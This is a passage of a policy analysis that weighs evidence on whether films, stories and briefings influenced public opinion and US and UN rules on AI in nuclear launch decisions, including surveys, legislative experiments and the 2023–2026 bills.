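Most respondents who explained their answers wanted regulation, but few linked that view to a particular film or story. Fifteen per cent of the Indian explanations were unusable, including some that were copied from websites or apparently written by AI. People are not very good at judging what has shaped their opinions. Bode and colleagues do not claim that fiction caused anyone's views.

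The survey is more useful for showing which stories people know. In all four countries, the most familiar story was that AI gives armed forces smarter and more capable weapons. People also named this story most often as one that had influenced them. In open-ended answers, many worried about malicious users or faulty technology. Bode and colleagues therefore suggest that the *Terminator* image may be less influential than many people assume. The Future of Life Institute might find this encouraging, since *Artificial Escalation* does not depend on a machine rebellion.

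For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Support for military AI was much higher among people who believed AI was beneficial in general and among those with hawkish views on foreign policy. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mostly affected views of fully autonomous lethal force.

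Many people probably oppose letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, an extreme case of fully autonomous lethal force, before they see any film. A film may therefore do little to increase that opposition, just as *The Day After* could hardly increase support for a nuclear freeze. Opinion on AI decision support may be easier to change because people object to it less. *Artificial Escalation* is mostly about decision support, so it could plausibly do more for a broad rule than for a simple ban on machine launch.

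However, fear might not have the effect campaigners want. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of its military use, but found that they were more supportive. Possibly some people see AI as a dangerous technology that their own country needs. The finding is a correlation, and the survey covered military AI in general rather than nuclear command. Still, a film that convinced viewers that AI was powerful and dangerous might lead some of them to support its military use.

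### *Oppenheimer* and *A House of Dynamite*

Researchers found some evidence that seeing *Oppenheimer* increased support for negotiated arms control. They used nationally representative surveys in Italy from before and after the film's release, and adjusted for the fact that viewers were more likely to be young, male and highly educated. Seeing the film did not affect attitudes to unilateral disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons or their use.

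The effect is narrow, though it is more than the studies of *The Day After* found. The adjustments may also be incomplete, because people who choose to see a three-hour film about the atomic bomb may already be more interested in arms control than others of the same age and education.

Kathryn Bigelow's thriller *A House of Dynamite* (2025) is closer to nuclear command. A nuclear missile is heading for Chicago, American interceptors fail to stop it, and officials must work out who fired it and what to do next. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Frets Over 'A House of Dynamite' Doomsday Scenario* (2025) reported that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the real interceptors, had disputed the plot in an internal memo on 16 October. The memo was partly meant to prepare the agency's leaders in case the film came up in conversation, according to The Japan Times (2025).

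The interceptors in the film have about a 50 per cent chance of success, but the agency's officials wrote that real-world results "tell a vastly different story", according to The Washington Times (2025). Senator Markey defended the film in a letter to Defence Secretary Hegseth that Markey's office published. He cited an American Physical Society report that interceptors had hit their targets in 55 per cent of 20 tests since 1999, and added that even these tests were unrealistically easy. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, also thought the film was closer to the truth than the Pentagon was, although she called the full answer "more nuanced" in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (2025).

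Although the memo treated the film partly as a threat, it also said the film "reinforces" the need for an active missile defence and "highlights that deterrence can fail", according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. Reagan had similarly planned to use *The Day After* to defend his own policy.

Arms control groups drew a different lesson from *A House of Dynamite*. Ploughshares' *Netflix and Not-So-Chill* directed readers to a guide by the communications group ReThink Media to help advocates talk about the film. In its *Film Perspective*, the Arms Control Association hoped the film would lead more people to "demand concrete action to reduce the nuclear danger", and said some survey data suggested it might. No before-and-after study of the film's audience appears to have been published, so its effect on public opinion is still unknown.

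## Do stories and briefings move legislators?

Campaigners may not need to change public opinion if they can persuade legislators directly. Political scientists have tested direct persuasion by randomly choosing which legislators receive a story, a fact sheet or a visit. No published trial appears to have covered nuclear weapons, but one was about AI policy. The results suggest stories get legislators' attention about as well as expert information does. There is much less evidence that either changes what legislators publicly support.

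### Stories and fact sheets about AI

In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether stories would interest legislators as much as hard facts, even on a subject as technical as AI.

Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails took three approaches:

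- a story about AI
- neutral, factual information about AI, with a fact sheet
- background on the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control

Each approach came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff mention one story about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021.

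An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, stories increased engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent. Schiff and Schiff concluded that the two were equally effective. The ethical and economic versions also did about equally well.

These are relative increases, so the absolute effect depends on how many control offices engaged. The table below uses invented control rates to show the possible range, and assumes that about 2,430 offices received each approach.

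| Assumed control rate | Control offices engaged | With expert information | With a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 62 | 65 |
| 5% | 122 | 156 | 163 |
| 10% | 243 | 311 | 326 |

Cold emails to legislators usually get few replies. When the Schiffs and a colleague emailed 7,355 state legislators a survey about AI that December, 129 offices took part, or about 2 per cent. Clicking on a link is easier than filling in a survey, so the click rate for the control emails could have been higher. If it was 2 per cent, stories got clicks from only 16 more offices than the control emails did, and from three more than expert information did.

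Clicking a link also doesn't commit a legislator to anything. An aide may have clicked it, and some offices probably opened a story because they disagreed with it. The emails linked to different things, so some people may have found a story more inviting than an organisation's website. Schiff and Schiff describe stories as at least as "persuasive" as expert information, but they measured interest rather than opinions.

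The results may not apply to nuclear command either. State legislators have no say over nuclear weapons, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT's release, when many offices knew little about AI. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy, so the topic's novelty may have helped. But engagement was also higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and Congress has far more staff than any state legislature.

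The experiment's most important limitation as evidence about the campaign's films is that at least some of its stories were about real events, such as Williams's arrest, which a legislator could check. The experiment therefore gives more direct support for telling Congress about the false alarm of 1979 than for showing it the fictional film *Artificial Escalation*.

### Framing in a legislative debate

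Legislators were about as likely to open a link in an ethical message as in an economic one, but a similar choice of message can matter a great deal when they vote. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combined the survey of 129 offices with case studies of state AI laws.

A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the Republican sponsor argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill then passed unanimously. Supporters of a 2021 Colorado bill on insurance pricing kept their focus on discrimination, and that bill passed on a party-line vote.

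Four case studies cannot show that framing caused these results, since the bills and the states differed in other ways. The survey also found that two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Bills to prevent machines from launching nuclear weapons have had sponsors from both parties, and campaigners could lose some Republican support if they present a ban as the first step towards regulating AI in general.

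Legislators in the survey also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. On security and economic competitiveness, academics and think tanks came third on average in both parties. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. The third-place ranking for academics and think tanks gives campaigners some reason to rely on expert endorsements, although politicians may not be entirely frank about whom they listen to.

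### Asking legislators for public support

A message can improve one measure of engagement without improving another. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed state legislators about childhood trauma. The first email's view rate was 43 per cent higher when it included both economic evidence and data on the legislator's own state than when it included only the state data. But adding the economic evidence had no effect on how many legislators clicked on the policy brief or asked to consult the researchers.

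Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether factual information from lobbyists led legislators to publicly support a proposal, an outcome closer to a vote. They ran four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, working with three lobbyists on real proposals. Each lobbyist gave the information to randomly chosen legislators.

| Experiment | Who provided information, and how | Sign of support | Control | Lobbyist | Legislative staffer |
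|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2016) | A veterans' advocate or a legislative staffer, in person | Co-sponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| 2 (2016) | A college's lobbyist, by email | Tweeting support | 2.9% | 1.4% | – |
| 3 (2017) | The same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting support | 3.4% | 2.4% | – |
| 4 (2018) | The president of a trade association, by email | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% | – |

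None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. Contacting the same legislators in two successive years did not help either. Legislators may have missed some of the emails, but the veterans' advocate met 22 of his 24 assigned legislators and had good contacts in the legislature, and he still won no extra co-sponsors.

Camp and colleagues emphasize the staffer's results more, because the staffer gave legislators the same information as the advocate and seemed to get a much better response. They suggest that legislators trust a nonpartisan insider more than someone who wants their support. This is plausible, but the first experiment is weak evidence for it. By chance, the staffer was assigned two already popular bills disproportionately often. After the researchers adjusted for differences between bills, the staffer's effect fell from about 10 percentage points to 4, with a standard error of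 3.1, which is consistent with no effect.

An earlier trial in the same legislature provides better support. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Zelizer described briefing about 75 legislators on real bills on behalf of a caucus, a group of members with a shared interest. The briefings increased co-sponsorship by about 5 percentage points, from a base of nearly 10 per cent. Together, the two trials suggest that campaigners might do better to brief the staff of a sympathetic caucus or committee, who can then brief members.

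The setting may matter as well. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment, in which lobbying legislators' staff increased the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff to dinner rather than meeting them in the capitol building. If that result holds more widely, events like the Federation of American Scientists' gala in May 2026 might do more for a campaign than its reports.

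All four lobbying experiments also came late in the process, when most of the text was already settled. Camp and colleagues note that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while legislators are drafting a bill or setting the agenda. This is especially relevant to the annual defence bill, because a few committee members, staff and negotiators make most of the important choices about its text. A campaign could fail to persuade the average legislator and still get a sentence into the committee's draft. Such experiments would not detect that, because they need many legislators to compare.

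### Researchers who help congressional offices

The best experimental evidence from Congress itself is about a service for offices that want help with research. Crowley, Scott and colleagues studied 96 congressional offices in 2019, focusing on child and family policy (*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*).

In the treatment group, a policy specialist first met the office's staff and asked about their goals and what they needed to know. The project then matched the office with a small team of researchers with the right expertise. The researchers met the staff and could follow up with fact sheets, testimony or comments on draft legislation, but they did not lobby. Offices in the control group received only research-based material that was already public.

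Over the next six months, 23 per cent more of the treatment offices than of the control offices introduced a bill on children or families that referred to research in some way. Treatment offices also rated research 7 per cent more highly for understanding issues, but not for making specific policy decisions. They were no more likely than control offices to introduce bills on children or families overall.

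The project therefore seems to have changed how offices wrote bills, which is a stronger result than a click but well short of a new law. The measure was also generous, because a bill that only called for a study could count. The trial covered offices that had agreed to meet the project's staff about a subject they already worked on. An office with no interest in nuclear weapons would probably not have agreed.

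The Federation of American Scientists' workshop and roundtable were similar in that they brought researchers and congressional staff together without asking anyone to endorse a bill. But the organisers chose the subject and had no comparison group. A closer match would be a service that asked members of the armed services committees what they wanted to know about AI in nuclear command and found experts to answer. On the evidence from 2019, this might improve the bills those members already planned to write.

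### ControlAI's conversion rate

The most recent figures on AI briefings come from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff meet British parliamentarians and ask them to sign a statement that cites the risk of human extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The statement does not mention nuclear weapons.

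*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that by 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and 125 parliamentarians had signed in support of its campaign. About 48.5 per cent of politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. The post's two co-authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

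This is an impressive rate for a statement about human extinction, but it does not show that meetings changed anyone's mind. The politicians who accept an invitation probably already worry about AI. Suppose 160 of 1,400 parliamentarians agree to a meeting, and 80 of those 160 would have signed if someone had simply emailed them the statement. The campaign would then report a 50 per cent conversion rate even if its briefings persuaded nobody.

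The rate excludes politicians who signed without a meeting, and who clearly did not need one. It also excludes the many who never replied. ControlAI's signatories make up about 9 per cent of parliamentarians in Westminster and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings quite easily. It could invite politicians as usual and randomly split those who accept into two groups. It would meet the first group immediately and email the second group the statement while they wait a few months for their meeting. If many more of the first group had signed by the end of that wait, the briefings would account for the difference.

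The post also compares ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns and finds that it recruited parliamentarians unusually quickly for such a small organisation. One of the eight, the People's Pledge, gained the support of 87 MPs for a referendum on the European Union in about a year. ControlAI had roughly half as many MPs after 16 months. But 61 per cent of the public supported the referendum before the People's Pledge began, whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence.

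García Martínez (2026), who worked on the campaign, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 126 of 140 introductory briefings were with parliamentarians in person and only 14 were with staff alone. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began to introduce colleagues, and meetings became much easier to arrange. These introductions make the conversion rate even harder to interpret, because a politician introduced by a colleague may have been responding to that colleague rather than to the briefing.

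One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since tried to mention practical next steps earlier in the conversation. A legislator who has just watched *Artificial Escalation* could have the same question, since the film came with no request for a particular vote or bill.

Some signatories have also proposed legislation. In March 2026, MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI also wrote a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

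ControlAI also works in Washington, where it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The conversion rate covers only Britain, so it does not show how many of those offices later took a position.

### How the campaign against killer robots handled science fiction

Trials can measure how people respond to a message but provide little evidence of why campaigners chose it. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter studied that choice by interviewing leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observing their events.

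Carpenter found that the campaigners were wary of science fiction. In *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), an article for a general audience, she explains that a group of scientists and philosophers first raised the issue in 2009 and asked disarmament organisations for help. The organisations declined, partly because they feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of exploiting Hollywood fears, and did not launch a campaign until 2013.

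By then, newspapers had for years illustrated stories about military robots with pictures of the Terminator. The campaigners decided to use the term "killer robots" themselves and then move quickly to the facts. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, told Carpenter that science fiction was "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentioned it. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and its coordinator, Mary Wareham, kept telling reporters that the campaign was not about the Terminator.

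The campaigners also adapted their language to their audience. Their press releases used "killer robots", but their reports and remarks to governments used legal terms such as "meaningful human control". When diplomats met in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned *Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the formal debate. Instead, defenders of autonomous weapons brought up science fiction to portray the campaigners as alarmist. The Russian ambassador did much the same to Russell after *Slaughterbots*.

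Carpenter also sees a more helpful use for fiction, suggesting in the blog post *Friday Nerd Blegging* that jokes about films can act as a "lubricant" among specialists who disagree, because they make a heated argument less hostile. A legislator and a general who have both seen *WarGames* at least have an easy way to start a conversation.

Carpenter's research shows that experienced campaigners saw fiction as a risk to their credibility with officials. It is weaker evidence of how officials reacted, because Carpenter mostly interviewed campaigners and was broadly sympathetic to them. The research also predates *Slaughterbots*. When the campaign hosted a screening of that film for diplomats in 2017, it took a risk it had avoided three years earlier.

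### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

The strongest case of fiction reaching an official is President Reagan's viewing of *WarGames*. He watched it at Camp David on the evening of 4 June 1983, the day after it opened in American cinemas. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what happened next in his 2016 book *Dark Territory*.

The following Wednesday, Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear missiles and arms talks. He described the plot of the film at length, then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. Months of studies and meetings followed. On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set up a group of senior officials to oversee the security of government computers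 and communications. The directive gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own.

The beginning and end of this story are the easiest parts to confirm, since the film's release date and the directive are both public. The exchange between Reagan and Vessey depends mostly on Kaplan's account, published more than 30 years later. The link between Vessey's answer and the directive is the least certain part. The directive does not mention the film, and it refers to threats from foreign governments, terrorists and criminals.

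The government also had other reasons to act. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in a 1967 paper that outsiders could break into computers connected to a network. The film's writers had consulted him, so Reagan probably got from the film an expert warning that he might never have read in the paper. The NSA had an interest in supporting the directive because it stood to gain authority from it. In the summer of 1983, the press reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Reagan's question may well have sped up the work, but officials might have reached a similar policy without it.

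Congress left a clearer record of its interest in *WarGames*. In September 1983, a House subcommittee opened a hearing on computer security with a clip from the film, and a 17-year-old member of the Milwaukee group testified. In a report on a computer crime bill the following year, the House Judiciary Committee cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial into other machines. Congress enacted the first federal computer crime law that October. Here, too, the idea was older than the film, since Senator Abraham Ribicoff had proposed such a law in 1977.

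The evidence that *WarGames* influenced policy is stronger than the evidence for *The Day After*, which depressed Reagan without clearly changing his policy. *WarGames* raised a question that Vessey's staff could answer within a week, and members of Congress had a real break-in to compare with the film and an existing proposal to pass. It was also a commercial hit rather than a campaign film, so officials had less reason to suspect that someone was trying to influence them.

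The film's effect on policy was nevertheless narrow. It opens with a drill in which many missile officers fail to turn their launch keys, and the military then replaces them with a computer. The hacking would have been far less dangerous if people had still controlled the missiles. Reagan's directive and the computer crime law both dealt with unauthorised access to computers, and neither barred the government from letting a computer launch nuclear weapons.

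## Did the campaigns change the law?

By early December 2026, the only American law known to deal specifically with AI and nuclear launch was a statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal 2025. A binding ban had got as far as a Senate committee's draft. Both followed years of campaigning, but that does not show campaigners caused them. A government commission had recommended much the same thing in 2021, and the bills of 2026 followed a public fight between the Pentagon and an AI company.

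### From the 2021 commission to the 2023 bill

In its final report, published in March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI recommended that the United States declare openly that only a person may order the use of nuclear weapons, which the commission described as existing policy, and ask Russia and China to promise the same. It also rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, so it was not simply repeating what campaigners wanted.

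The Biden administration soon carried out the first half of the recommendation. In 2022 it joined Britain and France in promising to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and it repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. In a February 2023 declaration on military AI, the State Department urged all countries to do the same. The version that dozens of countries endorsed later that year left out the sentence on nuclear decisions.

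Human control was therefore already official policy when Senator Markey, Representative Lieu and their colleagues introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2023. *Artificial Escalation* came out almost three months later, so it cannot have prompted the bill.

The older campaign against autonomous weapons did influence the 2023 bill. In the bill's findings, the sponsors quote a December 2021 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, alongside the commission and the posture review. The report argued that robots lack the compassion to treat people humanely. Human Rights Watch, which helped to found Stop Killer Robots, published it a day after the *Slaughterbots* sequel came out, ahead of the same UN conference. The bill's main standard, meaningful human control, also comes from that campaign. Article 36, a small British group,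 began promoting the phrase in 2013.

This is the clearest written evidence that campaigners influenced any of the American texts, but it concerns a report and a legal concept, not a film.

The bill did not advance. The Senate version had only three co-sponsors, and AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) lists no action on it after its introduction on 1 May. AIP lists none on the House version either. Markey tried that summer to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill, but the final law for fiscal 2024 contained no launch ban. The stand-alone bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Some websites wrongly say that it passed, perhaps confusing it with the policy statement that Congress adopted in December 2024.

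### Three statements in late 2024

The US government made three commitments on AI and nuclear weapons within about two months. On 24 October 2024, in a framework on AI in national security, the White House prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. On 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 23 December, Biden signed the defence act for fiscal 2025, which contained the third commitment.

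Section 1638 of that act makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists three: how the weapons function, how crews confirm that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2023 bill did not cover the second of these. But Section 1638 is only a statement of policy, and it does not mention meaningful human control.

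The commission is the most likely source of the agreement with China, because it had recommended seeking one and American officials were publicly asking China and Russia for such a promise by May 2024. Campaigners could have reached officials on both sides through the Normandy P5 talks, which the Future of Life Institute helped to fund, but nobody has published evidence that these talks affected what the two presidents agreed.

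No public record appears to show who drafted section 1638, and the phrase "positive human actions" sounds more like the language of nuclear operations than of campaigning. Lieu, Markey and their co-sponsors had by then sought a ban for more than a year and a half. They may have kept the subject under discussion until negotiators would accept a weaker version, which would be a partial success for the groups that supported them.

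The defence act for fiscal 2026 appears to have added no ban on nuclear launches by AI. When Lieu and Markey described American law in their letter of September 2026, they still relied on the principle from the 2025 act, which suggests that Congress had passed nothing stronger since. In the 2026 act, Congress was more interested in protecting nuclear weapons programmes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the act made permanent the requirement to deploy at least 400 intercontinental missiles. It also set terms for fielding a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

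### The Anthropic dispute and the bills of 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's contract ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to drop these limits. Liang reports that the Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that no major American technology firm had faced before. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

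The dispute worried members of Congress for two reasons. If the Pentagon could use AI for any lawful purpose, the law was the only limit, and very few laws applied. The Pentagon had also shown that it would punish a company for setting its own limits.

Senator Slotkin responded in March with a bill that prohibits the military use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, for autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement, and for launching or detonating nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions closely match the limits in Anthropic's contract. Senator Gillibrand's bill of 2 June and the Coons-Reed bill of 8 June have the same three-part structure, although the details differ.

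Senator Coons' office explicitly ties the bill to "attempts by DOD to blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies" in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) makes the same link. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) describes the bill more broadly, as one of several responses from members worried that AI could make deadly decisions without human oversight.

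Anthropic's two limits did not include nuclear launch, and none of the sponsors' published explanations mentions the company's reported disagreement with the Pentagon over missile defence. The nuclear clause more likely came from ideas already in circulation, such as those in the 2023 bill and the 2024 policy statement. A senator listing things AI should never do could add nuclear launch with little research or controversy.

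The sponsors also argued differently from the campaigners. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Slotkin's office, begins by urging the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale". The first point in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Coons' office, is that China and Russia are moving fast. Slotkin's summary justifies the nuclear clause in two sentences, saying that these weapons can cause mass destruction and that the decision belongs to the commander in chief. It does not mention false alarms, automation bias or machines escalating a crisis, the main subjects of the films and briefing papers.

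Representative Beyer, one of the sponsors of the 2023 bill, also introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require human command responsibility over autonomous and AI-enabled weapons.

### How the wordings differ

All of these texts express the idea that a machine should not start a nuclear war, but they would have quite different effects.

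| Text | What it covers | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Launching a nuclear weapon, or choosing or engaging its targets, with an autonomous weapon that lacks meaningful human control | No federal money for it |
| Fiscal 2025 act, section 1638 | AI that compromises nuclear safeguards | Statement of policy |
| Slotkin, March 2026 | Launch or detonation | Prohibition |
| Gillibrand, 2 June 2026 | Selecting nuclear targets, and executing a launch or detonation | Prohibition |
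| Coons and Reed, 8 June 2026 | The decision to initiate a launch | Prohibition, unless another law provides otherwise |
| Senate committee draft, 10 June 2026 | The decision to initiate a launch or detonation | Prohibition |

The 2023 bill has a large gap, although its reference to meaningful human control makes it look the strictest. It applies only to an "autonomous weapons system" as Directive 3000.09 defines the term, which leaves out most decision support. Its definition of meaningful human control covers the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of use, but does not require that the person have enough time or reliable information. The bill would have used the directive's definition as it stood at enactment, so a later administration could not have changed the law's meaning by rewriting the directive.

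The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, the Coons-Reed bill, would prohibit the defence secretary from using "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for the launch decision. Because the ban covers autonomy as well as AI, it would also apply to a simple automatic system that launched whenever its sensors detected certain conditions, which might not count as AI. The bill exempts ten kinds of system, including mines and some defensive weapons, from its rules on testing and review, but none of those exemptions applies to the nuclear ban.

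The weak point of the Coons-Reed bill and the committee's draft is the word "decision". Lowther and McGiffin argue that in the automatic mode of their proposed dead hand, the president has already made the decision before any attack. A government lawyer could use this argument to claim that the system complied with either text. The argument would not work against Gillibrand's text, which bars AI from "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" no matter who decided. But her wording could also bar software that helps crews carry out an order the president has just given.

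The committee's only visible change to the Coons-Reed clause was to add "or detonation". The committee's staff may have taken this from Slotkin and Gillibrand, who had both already covered detonation, although it is an obvious addition.

The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The ban would probably have restricted the military, because the bill uses a definition of AI in existing law that includes systems which only make predictions or recommendations. A ban on using AI to select targets could therefore affect ordinary planning software. Gillibrand also wanted the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first used other high-risk AI in nuclear command. For a campaigner who worries about decision support, this notice might be more useful than the launch ban, since Congress would at least find out what the military was installing.

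### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9. Its Republican majority accepted most of the Coons-Reed text and substantial parts of a bill by Senator Kelly into the basic bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

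Kelly, Slotkin and Gillibrand then voted against the whole bill. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), the bill also authorised two new shorter-range nuclear weapons and 28 per cent more national defence spending than the previous year's act. A vote on a bill this large is almost no evidence of a senator's view of one clause on AI.

The same summary lists 18 provisions and requests related to nuclear weapons, but not the AI launch ban. This may just be because the ban appears among the rules on AI rather than those on nuclear forces. Still, the centre's sister organisation, Council for a Livable World, had endorsed the 2023 bill. If arms control groups had seen the ban as the result of their own long campaign, they would probably have drawn attention to it.

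For the next few months, the ban's prospects depended on matters unrelated to AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House voted 224–198 on 30 June to reject the terms for debating its version. Those terms would have allowed 312 amendments and attached a separate bill on voter eligibility. On 14 July, a Senate motion to take up its own version failed 50–46, ten votes short of the 60 it needed. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) indicates that by mid-October the full House had passed a bill, but the Senate's version was still the committee draft.

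Negotiators therefore had two quite different texts on military AI. The Senate committee wanted detailed rules and a launch ban, while the House committee had told the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues in the process.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a new text dated 8 December. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, the document in which negotiators explain a compromise, and includes unrelated measures on forests and water projects. It is unconfirmed whether the text keeps the ban on AI launch decisions. Its title on research and testing has no section on the subject, but this is weak evidence that the ban is gone. Coons and Reed wrote their rules for a chapter of acquisition law, and negotiators could have placed the ban in the titles on acquisition, cyber issues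 or nuclear forces. The text was not yet law.

### The record at the United Nations

The campaign against autonomous weapons is a useful comparison because it has lasted longer and aimed its films much more directly at decision-makers. Its results at the United Nations are mixed.

The first formal talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW began on 13 November 2017, the day *Slaughterbots* came out. Governments had agreed to hold the talks a year earlier, so the film did not cause them. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. The film's sequel appeared two weeks before the review conference of December 2021, where campaigners hoped that governments would agree to negotiate a treaty, but governments agreed only to keep talking. The CCW works by consensus, so a handful of military powers could block anything stronger.

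Supporters of a treaty then turned to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York. More than 150 countries supported another resolution in late 2025, but this time the United States voted against. The resolutions show broad diplomatic support but do not oblige any country to give up a weapon.

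The CCW expert group was due to finish its work in early September 2026 and report to another review conference in November. Neither meeting is known to have produced a treaty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for one by the end of 2026, but that now looks unachievable.

In late 2025 the General Assembly also passed a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Well over 100 countries voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. The United States opposed it even though keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons was already US policy. A government can evidently accept a principle and still refuse to let other countries supervise how it follows that principle at home.

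The campaign that put the most effort into films has not achieved a binding treaty in nine years, while a ban on AI launch decisions got into a Senate committee's draft with much less publicity. But the treaty is a harder goal, because it would take away autonomous weapons that armies want and are already buying. The launch ban would prohibit a system that no American official has publicly asked for. How much a government would have to give up seems to predict the results better than how much effort campaigners put in.

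### Weighing the explanations

Five explanations for the American record are plausible, and they are not mutually exclusive.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it does not account for |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 commission | The promises of 2022 and the agreement with China | Why a Senate committee adopted a ban in 2026 |
| Campaign pressure | The findings and main standard of the 2023 bill | Why later texts dropped the campaigners' language |
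| The Anthropic dispute | The timing of the 2026 bills and two of their three bans | Why the third ban was on nuclear launch |
| AI in the war with Iran | Concern about lethal targeting | The nuclear clause |
| Low cost | Republican support, and the loss of the targeting ban | Why the 2023 bill got nowhere |

The Anthropic dispute is the best explanation for the timing. Congress had ignored a launch ban for three years, and then several senators proposed one within a few months of the dispute. Coons cited the dispute as a reason, which is better evidence than the dates. But the war with Iran began at the end of February, as the dispute peaked, so the dates alone cannot separate their effects. The war probably did more for the rules on lethal force than for the launch ban, because people had died in strikes that critics connected with AI targeting, and no nuclear weapon was involved.

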